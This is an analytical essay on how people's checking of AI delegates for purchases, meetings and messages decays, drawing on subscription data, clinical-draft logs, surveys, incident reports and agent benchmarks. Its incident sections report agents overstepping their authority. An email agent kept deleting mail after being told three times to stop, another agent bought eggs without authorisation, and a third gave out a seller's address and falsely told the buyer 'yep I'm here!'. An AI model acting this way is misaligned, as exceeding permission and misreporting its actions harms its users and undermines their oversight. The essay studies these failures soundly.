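Einav and his co-authors examined ten subscription services and found that many more people dropped their subscriptions when their cards were replaced than at other times. They used the difference to estimate how often subscribers normally think about whether to continue. They concluded that inattention raised sellers' revenue by from 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid.

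The subscription records come closer than the others to counting uncaught errors. Under the definition used for delegates, renewing a service that the customer no longer wants is an error, even though the seller did exactly what the customer once asked. The errors are also silent, and they accumulate. If someone has a 10% chance each month of noticing an unwanted charge, they will pay it ten times on average before noticing it.

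The estimate depends on why people left. Some may have wanted the service but found it tiresome to enter a new card number, in which case replacing the card led them to cancel by mistake. Other customers never face the decision, because card networks sometimes pass the new number to the seller automatically. Self-selection is a smaller problem here than in the logs of coding agents, because banks replace cards for reasons that have little to do with any particular subscription.

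### Clinicians who leave the draft alone

People do not always come to accept what an automated system offers. Many US health systems now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians mostly ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs from a records system to track 75 healthcare professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts.

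The 19.4% is presumably a share of the messages that clinicians answered. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so if the figure were a share of all drafts, nearly every reply would have started from a draft.

Results elsewhere were similar. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three other live trials, in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the second, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians, those with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying.

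The simplest explanation is that many of the drafts were not good enough. Use rose from 12% to 20% in the New York study after staff improved the AI's instructions. Use also reached 35.8% in a later phase of the trial for which Hu and colleagues report 17.5%, although nurses had joined by then and may have found the drafts more useful than the physicians did. The clinicians are therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that people check a reliable system less, but they do show that people don't automatically come to rely on a mediocre one.

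Low use of drafts does not show that clinicians check them carefully, because clinicians can ignore a draft without reading it. The logs also do not record how many errors remained in the drafts that clinicians sent. In the simulation with planted errors, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Clinicians could therefore reject four drafts in five and still miss most of the errors in the ones they send.

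### When doing nothing counts as consent

When clinicians do nothing, the reply stays a draft, but in the other settings the system acts unless someone stops it.

| Setting | If the person does nothing | What changed | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on automatic approval | The agent carries on | More automatic approval and more interruptions among experienced users | Which of the agent's actions were errors |
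| Partly automated car | The car keeps driving until its warnings run out | More distraction over four weeks in two of three groups | Which hazards drivers missed |
| Automatic payment | The money goes out | Higher electricity use and tolls, and subscriptions that outlast their use | Which purchases each customer regretted |
| AI-drafted clinical reply | Nothing goes out | More use after the drafts improved | Which errors remained in the replies sent |

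The harm from a lapse of attention depends on this difference. A clinician who stops looking at drafts loses some convenience, while a subscriber who stops looking at statements loses money every month. The card replacements are the strongest evidence that the default itself affects what people do, because the same customers kept paying when doing nothing meant renewal, and more of them left when it meant cancellation.

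However, requiring an action doesn't guarantee attention. Claude Code's approval prompts and Tesla's reminders also required an action, and many people apparently learned to do it without paying attention. Clicking "approve" or nudging a steering wheel takes about a second and can be done without thinking about what the system is doing. Using a clinical draft takes more effort, because a clinician has to choose it over writing their own reply and usually edits it before sending.

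In all four settings the system could also change while people were using it. Anthropic released better models, Volvo updated its software, toll operators raised their prices and hospitals rewrote the instructions for their drafts. A fall in checking that looks like complacency may be a response to a better system, and steady checking may be too little if the system has got worse. Telling the difference would require measuring the system's errors over the same months as the user's checks, and none of these records includes both for the same people.

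The evidence for a gradual decline is therefore mixed. The clearest fall in detection was among Anthropic's paid testers, and it happened within single sessions. The driving trial lasted weeks but included very little automated driving. The open-source reviewers became more approving over months, but the code may have improved during that time. The payment records cover years and show that inattention can last a long time, but customers may stop looking at their bills as soon as they sign up for automatic payment. If people using a delegate behave the same way, they could stop much of their checking on the day they turn on automatic purchasing, before the delegate has a track record.

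## Surveys and incident reports

Few people say they would turn on automatic purchasing. *Preference Is Not Permission* took its figures on delegated shopping from a trade article about a survey by the consulting firm Accenture. Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) report the survey itself in *Talk to my AI agent*. Accenture surveyed 25,590 people online in 16 countries in January 2026, when presumably few of them had an agent that could shop for them.

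| What the agent would do | What the person would still do | People willing |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a specific task, such as reordering or arranging a return | Give the instruction | 74% |
| Choose what to buy within a budget and stated preferences | Approve the choice before paying | 32% |
| Choose and buy within set limits | Set the limits | 9% |

The 74% figure covers negotiating deals and resolving complaints as well as buying. In the same survey, 74% also said they would rather rely on their own AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This second figure is hard to reconcile with the 9% unless most of these respondents imagined approving the purchase themselves.

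People were most willing to let an agent buy autonomously when the purchase was a recurring service such as insurance, a phone contract or utilities (12.5%, against 7.0% to 8.6% for other kinds of purchase). Recurring services involve the sort of regular payment that many customers in the card-replacement data kept making without thinking about it.

Other surveys give different numbers. In PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*, 49% of interested consumers would let an agent complete both routine purchases and larger ones that take research. If about 70% of consumers are interested, as the title suggests, that is about a third of all consumers. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* is closer to Accenture's result. It reports that some consumers are comfortable with an agent filling a cart, but the vast majority of those open to some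 autonomy would not let it pay. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because someone who would let an agent "complete" a purchase may still expect to check the cart first.

Wanting to approve a purchase is also different from checking it closely. One American whom Accenture interviewed wanted to review the agent's choices to make sure "they're what I really want". That person would probably check the first order carefully, but we can't tell whether they would check the fiftieth as carefully.

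In one survey, 31% of people said that trying cheap, low-risk purchases first would make them more comfortable with autonomous buying. Such trials are a sensible way to learn how an agent handles cheap purchases, but they would teach people little about how it handles expensive ones, like the $2,000 booking in the earlier example.

### What people say they check

Surveys about checking seem to contradict each other. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67% of 153 frequent chatbot users agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. It also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified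 AI output.

Someone who looks up medical facts but not recipe ideas could truthfully be in both the 67% and the 66%. The samples also differ. Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities, and 70% of them were students. Some respondents may also say they double-check because that answer sounds responsible.

In Ryser and colleagues' own survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries, about 11% described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One of them would never trust ChatGPT with important and complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for "everyday questions or purchasing decisions". This is only one person, but they counted shopping among the things that need less checking.

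Pyae's main result was a correlation of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17) between how far participants generally trusted the chatbot's answers and how far they double-checked them, both self-rated on a five-point scale. This challenges the usual view that trust reduces checking. Pyae concludes that checking is a routine people can keep up whether or not they trust the chatbot. About two thirds of participants also preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically, and those who trusted it more were, if anything, slightly keener on this.

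Two problems make this result less certain. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, perhaps without reading them, which tends to push correlations upwards. Without those five, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so the data are compatible with a modest tendency for trusting people to check less. Pyae also measured trust and checking with only one question each, which adds noise and usually pulls a correlation towards zero.

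A larger problem is that Pyae compared different people at one moment, while review decay is a change within one person over time. Some people may trust the chatbot because they check it a lot and find it mostly right. Others may trust it and stop checking. The first group would make the correlation positive and the second negative, so the two could cancel out. Checking could also have fallen for everyone in the sample over the previous year without affecting the correlation.

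The participants most often said they always verified facts (68%) and numbers (52%), which they can look up. These checks also differ from checking a delegate's choices, because a user can't look up whether, for example, the delegate chose the right jam.

### Six months of growing use

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Each time, participants worked on four maths problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints. Those who used ChatGPT also said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it.

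The share of participants who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants remained confident that their solutions were right, but became less confident that they could prove it on the harder problems. On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were correct, and the share of participants who believed theirs was correct was about 35 percentage points higher.

People seem to have come to rely on AI more while feeling less able to check it. But only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three rounds, and they were not all the same people. In the smaller rounds, one person's answer moves a percentage by four or five points. The researchers call this a pilot study and did no significance tests.

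A drop in participants' confidence in their checking also doesn't show that they checked less. They may have become more realistic about what they could prove. Lower confidence could still lead to less checking, because under the checking rule, e > k/(dL), people who expect to miss an error have a lower d and so less reason to look for it. The study did not measure whether this happened.

### Why stated caution may not last

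The people who told Accenture that they wanted to approve every purchase were mostly imagining an agent they had never used. Under the checking rule, a user should check every purchase when the agent is unfamiliar. In the earlier $40 example, a user who didn't know the error rate at the start had good reason to check the first 127 purchases and then stop. Someone could therefore insist on approval in a survey and give it up ten months later because the agent had become familiar, without having become less careful.

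People may also stop checking without noticing, as one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted they might. People who do this can't predict the change in a survey or report it accurately afterwards. Others may keep approving every purchase, as they said they would, but stop reading what they approve.

Logs of coding agents are consistent with this, since experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as new users. But people can also do less than they say they are willing to do. *Preference Is Not Permission* notes that few people have so far used the checkout features that large platforms built for AI agents. To measure the gap between what people say and what they do, a researcher would have to question the same people before they got a delegate and after months of using it, then compare their answers with a record of which confirmations they opened.

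### Summer Yue's inbox

Unlike surveys, incident reports begin with an error that people failed to catch. The case most clearly linked to an agent's past success happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who described it in posts on X in February 2026. Willison (2026) and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reproduce the posts.

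Yue had been using an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through a small "toy" inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. This worked well for weeks. She then gave it her real inbox with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of room, and the software compressed the earlier conversation. According to Yue, her instruction was lost in the compression, and the agent began deleting emails without asking.

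Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and by 6:03 she had told the agent to stop three times. It carried on until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox", which seems to be an exaggeration. In a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Mail services usually keep archived emails indefinitely and trashed ones for some weeks, so she may have been able to restore many of them.

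Yue wrote that she "got overconfident" because the workflow had succeeded on the toy inbox for weeks. But she was still reviewing the agent's work. She had told it to wait for approval, had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in its files, and was watching closely enough to object while it was still deleting. Success seems to have made her less cautious about giving the agent a bigger job. Its record with a small inbox was poor evidence about a large one, because the failure had a cause that could not have shown up in the small inbox.

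She also gave her explanation after the event, in reply to someone who had asked whether she was testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a "rookie mistake". People who explain an embarrassing error in public may overestimate the role of overconfidence. Still, she is the only user in these cases who linked the error to earlier success.

### Two orders of eggs

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In his article, which the NZ Herald republished, he describes walking away from his computer while the agent searched. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase from the grocery service Instacart. Operator had ordered eggs for $13.19, and with the tip, delivery and other fees, the total was about $31. A photograph in the AI Incident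 Database's copy of the article shows the eggs on his doorstep, so the alert did not prevent the delivery.

A good record can't explain why Fowler had stopped watching Operator. That week it had booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook setting for him, but it had also got a calendar date wrong and failed to find useful research. He was still checking its answers. When it reported an internet plan for $13 a month, he looked at its browser and saw that it had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than his current one.

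He had also asked only for a search, so he had no purchase to review. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask for confirmation before buying anything. Approval prompts don't protect a user when they fail to appear, however carefully the user would have read them. The agent's own report would not have been a reliable check either, because it misstated the total as $19.68.

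Matt Smith received 72 unwanted eggs in November 2026. Unlike Fowler, he had a cart to review before they arrived. Landymore quotes him as saying it was the "first time I've experienced a real-world consequence for an LLM hallucination", which suggests he hadn't noticed any earlier errors with such consequences.

The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of Smith's shopping list. Smith replied that eggs weren't on the list. He discovered the error only when the eggs arrived. His account doesn't show that he missed it because he was checking less, since he may have read the cart as carefully as ever and overlooked the eggs.

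### A buyer at the door

Meta released its personal agent Muse in the United States on 22 September 2026. Within days, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, used it to manage his Facebook Marketplace listings. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that a man named Usman asked about a keyboard, agreed on a price believing he was talking to Robb, and received Robb's address. Usman drove there with his wife and daughter and waited 20 minutes. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, also reported that Muse had arranged the pickup without Robb's knowledge.

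The agent's messages hid the problem. When Usman wrote that he had arrived, the agent replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was not at home. An hour after Usman gave up, the agent apologised for having "got tied up". Robb first wrote to Usman himself about 24 hours later, and said he had never received a notice about the sale or the visit. By then Usman already had Robb's address, which an apology could not undo.

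Robb and Meta disagree about whether Muse did anything unauthorised. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but said he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. According to a Chinese report on the case, 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton said that in similar complaints Muse had turned out to be following users' direct instructions. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) says it is unclear whether Muse overstepped its permissions or used one it already had. Either way, Muse's action was an error by the definition used for delegates, because Robb would have rejected the visit if he had known about it.

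The case doesn't show review decay, because Muse was too new to have built up a track record. Robb might have found the conversation if he had opened his Marketplace messages that day, but nothing prompted him to. The case is more like automatic payment, where people may stop looking as soon as they turn it on.

### The errors nobody reports

An error becomes a public report only if someone notices it, realises the agent caused it, and thinks it is worth reporting. Having an audience also helps. Yue works on AI safety at Meta, and her post drew nearly 10 million views. Fowler writes a newspaper column, and the AI Incident Database entry about his eggs is based on his article. Robb reviews technology, and Smith is an investor who posts on X.

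All four errors were also hard to miss for long. The signs were a stream of deletions, a card alert, an enormous delivery of eggs and a stranger at the door. A user who pays $2 too much for detergent probably never finds out, and would have little reason to post about it if they did.

Incident reports can be a very misleading sample of agents' errors because people are more likely to notice and report dramatic errors than quiet ones. Suppose agents make 10,000 dramatic errors and 90,000 quiet ones. If people notice 90% of the dramatic errors and report one in 100 of those they notice, they file 90 reports. If they notice 10% of the quiet errors and report one in 1,000 of those, they file nine. About 91% of the reports would then be about dramatic errors, although 90% of the errors were quiet. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

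Some people are unsure whether they have missed an AI's errors. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of the participants who used AI chatbots had noticed the AI making something up, 18% said they had never experienced it, and 14% were not sure. When the researchers showed participants an example of such an error, one was alarmed because they had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, and wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Those summaries may or may not have contained errors.

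Reports also leave out the people who stopped checking and were not harmed. Even if every user in the news had stopped checking after months of success, we would still need to know how many others had done the same, and how often people who kept checking missed errors. Muse had about three million downloads, but without a count of its errors or of the people who reviewed its messages, we can learn almost nothing about the risk from one bad sale.

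The number of reports can fall because users check less. If users in the example became half as likely to notice quiet errors, they would report four or five instead of nine, even though the agents made just as many. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that agents had improved or that users were checking less.

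## Which errors are left to catch in purchases, scheduling and messages

Researchers can test how often an AI system is right, which incident reports can't show. Some have asked language models to predict what a particular person would choose, and others have given agents errands to run. These tests don't measure a delegate's error rate in daily use, but they show which kinds of error the user is likely to have to catch.

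### Predicting one person's choices

A digital twin is a language model that, given detailed information about one person, answers questions as that person would. A delegate needs something similar to work out what its user wants. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews and surveys. They have since revised the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, made twins of 2,058 Americans from their answers to hundreds of questions. They tested the twins on further questions, including 40 about whether to buy a product at a given price. Both teams also asked people the same questions again at least two weeks later, to see how often they gave the same answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins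 are Funhouse Mirrors*, then ran 19 studies with 1,784 of the people from *Twin-2K-500*.

| Study | Accuracy of the twins | Accuracy without the personal detail | People's agreement with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 72.8% | 60.4% (demographics only) | 79.5% |
| Toubia and colleagues | 71.7% | 59.2% (random guesses) | 81.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | 74.8% | 74.6% (demographics only) | Not reported |

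In the first two studies, the twins' accuracy was 92% and 88% of people's agreement with themselves. These ratios overstate how well the twins did. In the second study, near misses earned partial credit, so random guesses scored 59.2%. The twins closed only 56% of the gap between random guessing and people's agreement with themselves.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that noise in people's answers limits how closely a twin can match them. That limit can still be higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Someone who picks coffee over tea nine times in ten will make the same choice on two occasions 82% of the time, but a twin that always predicted coffee would be right 90% of the time.

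In the third study, the most discouraging for delegates, hundreds of personal answers made the twins hardly more accurate on new topics than 14 demographic facts did. The personal answers raised the average correlation between people and their twins from 0.15 to 0.20, so the twins captured slightly more of how each person differed from others. A delegate needs to account for those differences. If it bought what the average shopper buys, it would order ordinary milk, which suits most households, even for one that needs lactose-free.

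In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had forty people each do two shopping tasks with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and then had their twins repeat the tasks. The twins' F1 score for matching people's decisions about whether to buy anything was 0.9 out of 1, but a twin that always bought something would score the same if people bought something 82% of the time. Only about 2% of the twins chose the same product as their person. A different choice isn't necessarily an error, since a shopper may be happy with any of several monitors and might not pick the same one twice.

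*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models information closer to what a delegate would have. The researchers collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days and asked 54 models to predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. With the log alone, the best model got 55.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The best score overall was 73.2%, from a model that also received a profile of the person and a vague summary of their answers to the same questions. About half of the events in the logs were AI-written additions, some of them planted as clues, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed them.

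All these tests covered choices that the model had not seen the person make. A delegate that reorders last week's coffee has a much easier task.

### Errands with something left unsaid

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone. The agents received a log of 3,051 past events in an invented user's life, followed by requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log showed which restaurant the user meant but not the time or the number of people, so the agent had to ask.

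The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the choices that depended on the user right. It got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. In many of the others, the user would have had a booking or order with mistakes they could see only by reading the details.

Agents had most trouble with details that only the user could supply. The best one asked about 44% of these and got 51% right. In some failed runs, the agent noticed that a detail was missing but guessed instead of asking. In others, it never noticed. For example, an agent booking a round trip accepted the travel dates that the app had already filled in.

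These failure rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. The researchers chose requests with missing details and, where possible, made the right answer differ from the app's default so that a lucky guess would fail. The tests also used only one invented user.

With Claude Sonnet 5, telling the agent to clear up ambiguities before it started raised the share of tasks done entirely right from 39% to 54%. But the agent contacted the user 1.37 times per task instead of 0.24, and more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

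*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in a simulated world of businesses, inboxes and phone lines. The researchers work for Wajo AI, which makes Fo, the assistant that scored best. Fo completed 71% of the errands. Three language models with the same tools and only one sentence of instructions completed 50% to 64%. The open-source assistant OpenClaw completed 42% of the errands given to both it and Fo.

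The researchers also set traps. In some, the user's wording suggested sending a message but did not authorise it, such as a request to "see what Dana thinks" about an unapproved draft. In others, the assistant could reveal a private detail on a thread that other people read. Fo did only what the user had agreed to in 94% of these runs, compared with 59% to 75% for the three models and 74% for OpenClaw.

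The 94% comes from tasks that all contained a temptation, so the 6% rate of overstepping applies to errands of that kind, not to everyday errands in general. If one real errand in 50 contains a similar temptation, Fo would overstep in about 0.12% of errands, and if one in five does, in about 1.2%. Wajo did not measure how often real users' errands contain one. It also built the errands around setbacks, such as a vendor who never replies, so completion in ordinary use may well be higher. We can't treat the 29% of errands that Fo did not complete as silent errors, because users may notice when an assistant abandons an errand.

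Wajo's staff read every violation that the automatic graders flagged. They judged none of Fo's to be clear harms, compared with 15 to 34 for each of the three models. A reader with no stake in Fo might have set a different threshold for clear harm.

### The right item without permission

For *Preference Is Not Permission*, 15 annotators judged 270 cases about clothes and hotels. Each case included a shopper's profile, and the annotators decided as that shopper whether an agent should leave the item alone, ask first or buy it automatically. The researchers then gave cases like these to 16 language models.

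In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled their main concern, the price was normal and they could undo the purchase. Even then, 37 of 63 judgments were against buying automatically. Of these, 33 were in favour of asking for confirmation first, and only four were against the purchase altogether.

The models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the annotator had not authorised it. Not all of these purchases are errors in the sense used for delegates, because someone who wants the agent to ask before buying a jacket may well say yes. An agent that buys it without asking has overstepped, but has still bought something the user wanted. The instructions to complete the purchase and contact the user only if truly necessary also pushed the models towards buying.

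Purchases that poorly match the shopper's taste are closer to real errors. The models went ahead with 89% of these purchases. Annotators allowed an automatic purchase in only 29% of their judgments and ruled the purchase out altogether in 24%.

No single rule would have suited all the annotators, who were unanimous in only 20% of the cases that several of them judged. After training on 30 to 40 of one person's judgments, a simple statistical model typically predicted 79% of the rest correctly, compared with about 68% for always giving that person's more common answer. But for the one annotator who judged all 270 cases, a model trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, got only about a third of the three-way choices right, which is no better than guessing.

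The annotators were role-playing, and nobody asked them the same questions twice, so some of their disagreement may come from unclear cases rather than stable differences in what people would allow.

### A wrong variant on final sale

Suppose a delegate finds the running shoes its user likes but orders them in standard width when the user needs wide. The brand, colour and price are right, and only one word in the confirmation is wrong. *iPrefBench* gives the similar example of a game controller that doesn't work with the user's console.

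The shop can't notice such an error, because it is selling exactly what the delegate ordered. Someone else in the household might spot the wrong milk, but probably not the wrong shoe width. That leaves the user, who can notice the error when approving the purchase, reading the confirmation or trying on the shoes.

How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the shop accepts returns. If the user can send back the $120 shoes, missing the error might cost $8 in postage and $10 worth of time. With the earlier figures of $0.25 for a check and an 80% detection rate, checking is worthwhile if more than about one such order in 58 is wrong. On final sale the user could lose the whole $120, so checking is worthwhile if more than one order in 384 is wrong. The check must also come before the purchase, because reading the confirmation after a final sale can't prevent any of the loss.

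The annotators seem to have thought so too. They agreed most about final-sale items, where nearly all wanted the agent to ask first. How often the models held back depended on the user's wording. With clothes, they held back from 92% of final-sale purchases when the user had told them to ask if in any doubt, but from only 17% when told not to bother checking.

A user might easily switch to the second instruction after months of correct grocery orders. This would spare them some needless prompts about groceries but also remove the check on final-sale shoes.

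Reordering the usual printer paper is at the opposite extreme. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) classifies decisions by how well people can state their preferences in advance, how easily they can verify the outcome and how much is at stake, and it gives this purchase as a case for full delegation. If the delegate gets the order wrong, the user will find out when they print and will lose very little.

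### An accepted meeting in a slot that looked free

Suppose a user keeps Thursday evenings free for a phone call with their sister but has never put it in the calendar. A supplier suggests meeting on Thursday at six, and the delegate finds the slot empty and accepts.

The calendar now shows a meeting and no clash. The supplier is satisfied, and the sister doesn't know anything has happened. Only the user can notice the problem beforehand, but they have to remember something that isn't in the calendar, so they could read every entry and still miss it.

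Unlike the buyer of final-sale shoes, the user usually has several days to fix the mistake, but fixing it gets harder as the meeting approaches. On Monday, a short apology is enough. By Thursday afternoon, the supplier may already be travelling. After the meeting, the user can arrange another call, but that would hardly make up for missing a school play because of the delegate's scheduling.

Checking each meeting takes little time because one look at the calendar covers many. If someone spends two minutes on Sunday reviewing a week with eight new meetings, each check takes 15 seconds, or about $0.13 at the rate used above. A weekly review comes too late for a meeting that the delegate accepts on Monday for Tuesday.

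There is little evidence about how often delegates make this mistake. Olieslagers and colleagues found that on email threads the user had handed over, Fo accepted meetings as readily with its guardrails on as with them off, because no guardrail covered the situation. One of the plain language models often agreed when a vendor asked it to set up a monthly reminder in the user's name. But the simulated users in tests like these have only the plans the researchers wrote down, so the tests can't show how often an accepted meeting displaces something a real user values more.

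### A reply that promises or reveals too much

A delegate might politely answer a colleague's request with "Happy to, I'll send it by Friday" when the user has no time to do the work. Or it might decline a dinner invitation with a polite, truthful reply that tells everyone on the thread about the user's hospital appointment.

Only the user can recognise the error before the message goes out. Afterwards, a mistaken promise tends to be discovered when the other person relies on it. An unwanted disclosure may never be discovered, because the people who read about the appointment can't know that the user wanted to keep it private and so have no reason to mention it.

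The user can withdraw a promise, though this takes an apology and loses some goodwill. Once the other guests know about the appointment, the user can't undo the disclosure. Checking a disclosure, like checking a final sale, therefore helps only if it happens before the delegate acts.

A user can read a short draft in perhaps half a minute, but also has to check who will receive it. A home address is fine in a delivery form but out of place in a group thread about a birthday dinner. If an approval prompt shows the text without the recipients, the user can't tell from the prompt whether the address should be there.

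Olieslagers and colleagues set traps to test whether AI delegates would reveal a private detail. The three plain models kept the detail private in 62% to 82% of runs, and Fo did in 91%. Even with its guardrails on, Fo wrote a relative's diagnosis or the user's phone number into its messages, but a separate check usually removed the detail before the message went out.

This check caused errors of its own. In most of the messages it changed, it removed something the user had asked to share, such as their travel dates. Like other omissions, this would be hard for the user to notice.

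Asking the user first could also lead to approval fatigue if it happens often. The simulated user replied to Fo 0.82 times per trap task, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 times for the plain models. Fo still got 0.42 replies per task in the matching tasks, where the user always wanted the assistant to go ahead.

### After a change in tastes or circumstances

A delegate bases its choices on what its user did in the past. While the user's life stays the same, those choices are usually right, and the delegate builds up a long correct record. When the user becomes lactose intolerant, moves house or starts a new job, several of the delegate's habits become wrong at once. They stay wrong until the user corrects them or the delegate has seen enough new behaviour.

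Such a change often follows a stable period in which the user had good reason to stop checking, though a long correct record doesn't make the change more likely. Errors also cluster when the delegate is new and has little information, but the user is probably still reading everything then.

Suppose a delegate places 150 grocery orders in a year and normally gets 0.5% of them wrong. The user's diet changes once, and half of the next ten orders are wrong. The delegate would make five errors in those ten orders and 0.7 on average in the other 140, so about 88% of the year's errors would fall in 7% of the orders. A user who notices 80% of the errors in the orders they check would catch about 0.3 errors on average by checking ten orders at random, and four by checking the ten after the change. They would need to catch only the first, because they could then tell the delegate about the new diet.

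The counting rule for estimating an error rate works only if the rate stays constant. After 127 correct orders, it gives an estimate of just under 0.8%. That may describe the orders so far fairly, but it doesn't apply to the next order if the user's diet changed yesterday.

*iPrefBench* includes some evidence that agents handle changes in a user's preferences badly. In ten of its tasks, the user's recent behaviour differed from their older habits, as when someone who used to book window seats had switched to the aisle. On these tasks, agents got fewer of the user-dependent choices right than they did overall but carried out the required actions about as well, so an agent could book a valid ticket for the wrong seat. Ten tasks are very few, and they may simply have been harder than the rest. They were also easier than real life in one way, because the log already showed several months of aisle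 seats, evidence that a delegate doesn't have just after a change.

The agents did become more careful when the problem was visible, asking 2.3 times as many questions as usual if the user's preferred option was unavailable. When the user's wishes change, the agent meets no such obstacle, because the shop still sells the brand of milk the user used to want.

More history may make an agent less likely to ask the user questions. As Ning and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.8-27B, more of the log, the share of necessary questions that it asked fell from 34% to 21%. The log helped the model infer the user's habits and avoid needless questions, but not recognise what the log couldn't contain. A delegate with years of records might therefore ask few questions when the user has changed and no longer checks its work.

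The user often knows about a change before the delegate does. Someone who starts a new job knows that their old lunch order and meeting times no longer apply. But they may not think to tell the delegate, and gradual changes in their own taste can be hard to notice.

### One month of all three tasks

The formula U = e(1 − cd) gives the rate of uncaught errors for one kind of action. Multiplying that rate by the number of actions in a month and the average loss from an uncaught error gives the expected monthly loss. The figures below are illustrative, and the losses include embarrassment and wasted time as well as money.

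| Task | Actions | Error rate | Review rate | Detection rate | Errors | Uncaught errors | Loss per uncaught error | Uncaught loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 60 | 5% | 50% | 80% | 3 | 1.8 | $6 | $10.80 |
| Meetings | 20 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 1 | 0.7 | $30 | $21.00 |
| Messages | 100 | 1% | 20% | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | $60 | $54.00 |

Purchases account for three of the five errors but only 13% of the uncaught loss. Messages account for 63% of that loss, although the delegate gets 99 out of 100 messages right. A user who judged the delegate by how often it was wrong would worry most about purchases.

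An extra check may be worth most on a task other than the one with the greatest uncaught loss. One more check saves edL on average, or $0.24 for a purchase, $0.90 for a meeting and $0.30 for a message. If each check costs $0.25, the user gains most by checking more meetings. Reading the other 80 messages would cost $20 and save $24, a net gain of only $4. It would still leave $30 of uncaught loss, because the user recognises only half of the errors they read.

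The user can save more by reading the riskiest messages instead of a random sample. Suppose that ten of the 100 messages go to a group or promise something, and that these ten contain 80% of the errors. Reading only those ten costs $2.50 and saves $24 on average, while reading 20 at random, as in the table, costs $5 and saves $6. The review rate falls from 20% to 10%, and the uncaught loss from messages falls from $54 to $36. This works only if the user or the delegate can tell which messages are risky, and some risky messages may look routine.

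A change in circumstances can change how the tasks rank by loss. If the user starts a new job that month and the error rate for meetings rises from 5% to 25%, the delegate makes five scheduling errors instead of one. If the user checks as before, 3.5 of them get through and cost $105, almost twice as much as the errors in messages. Checking all 20 meetings instead of half of them reduces the loss to $60 and takes an extra $2.50 worth of time.
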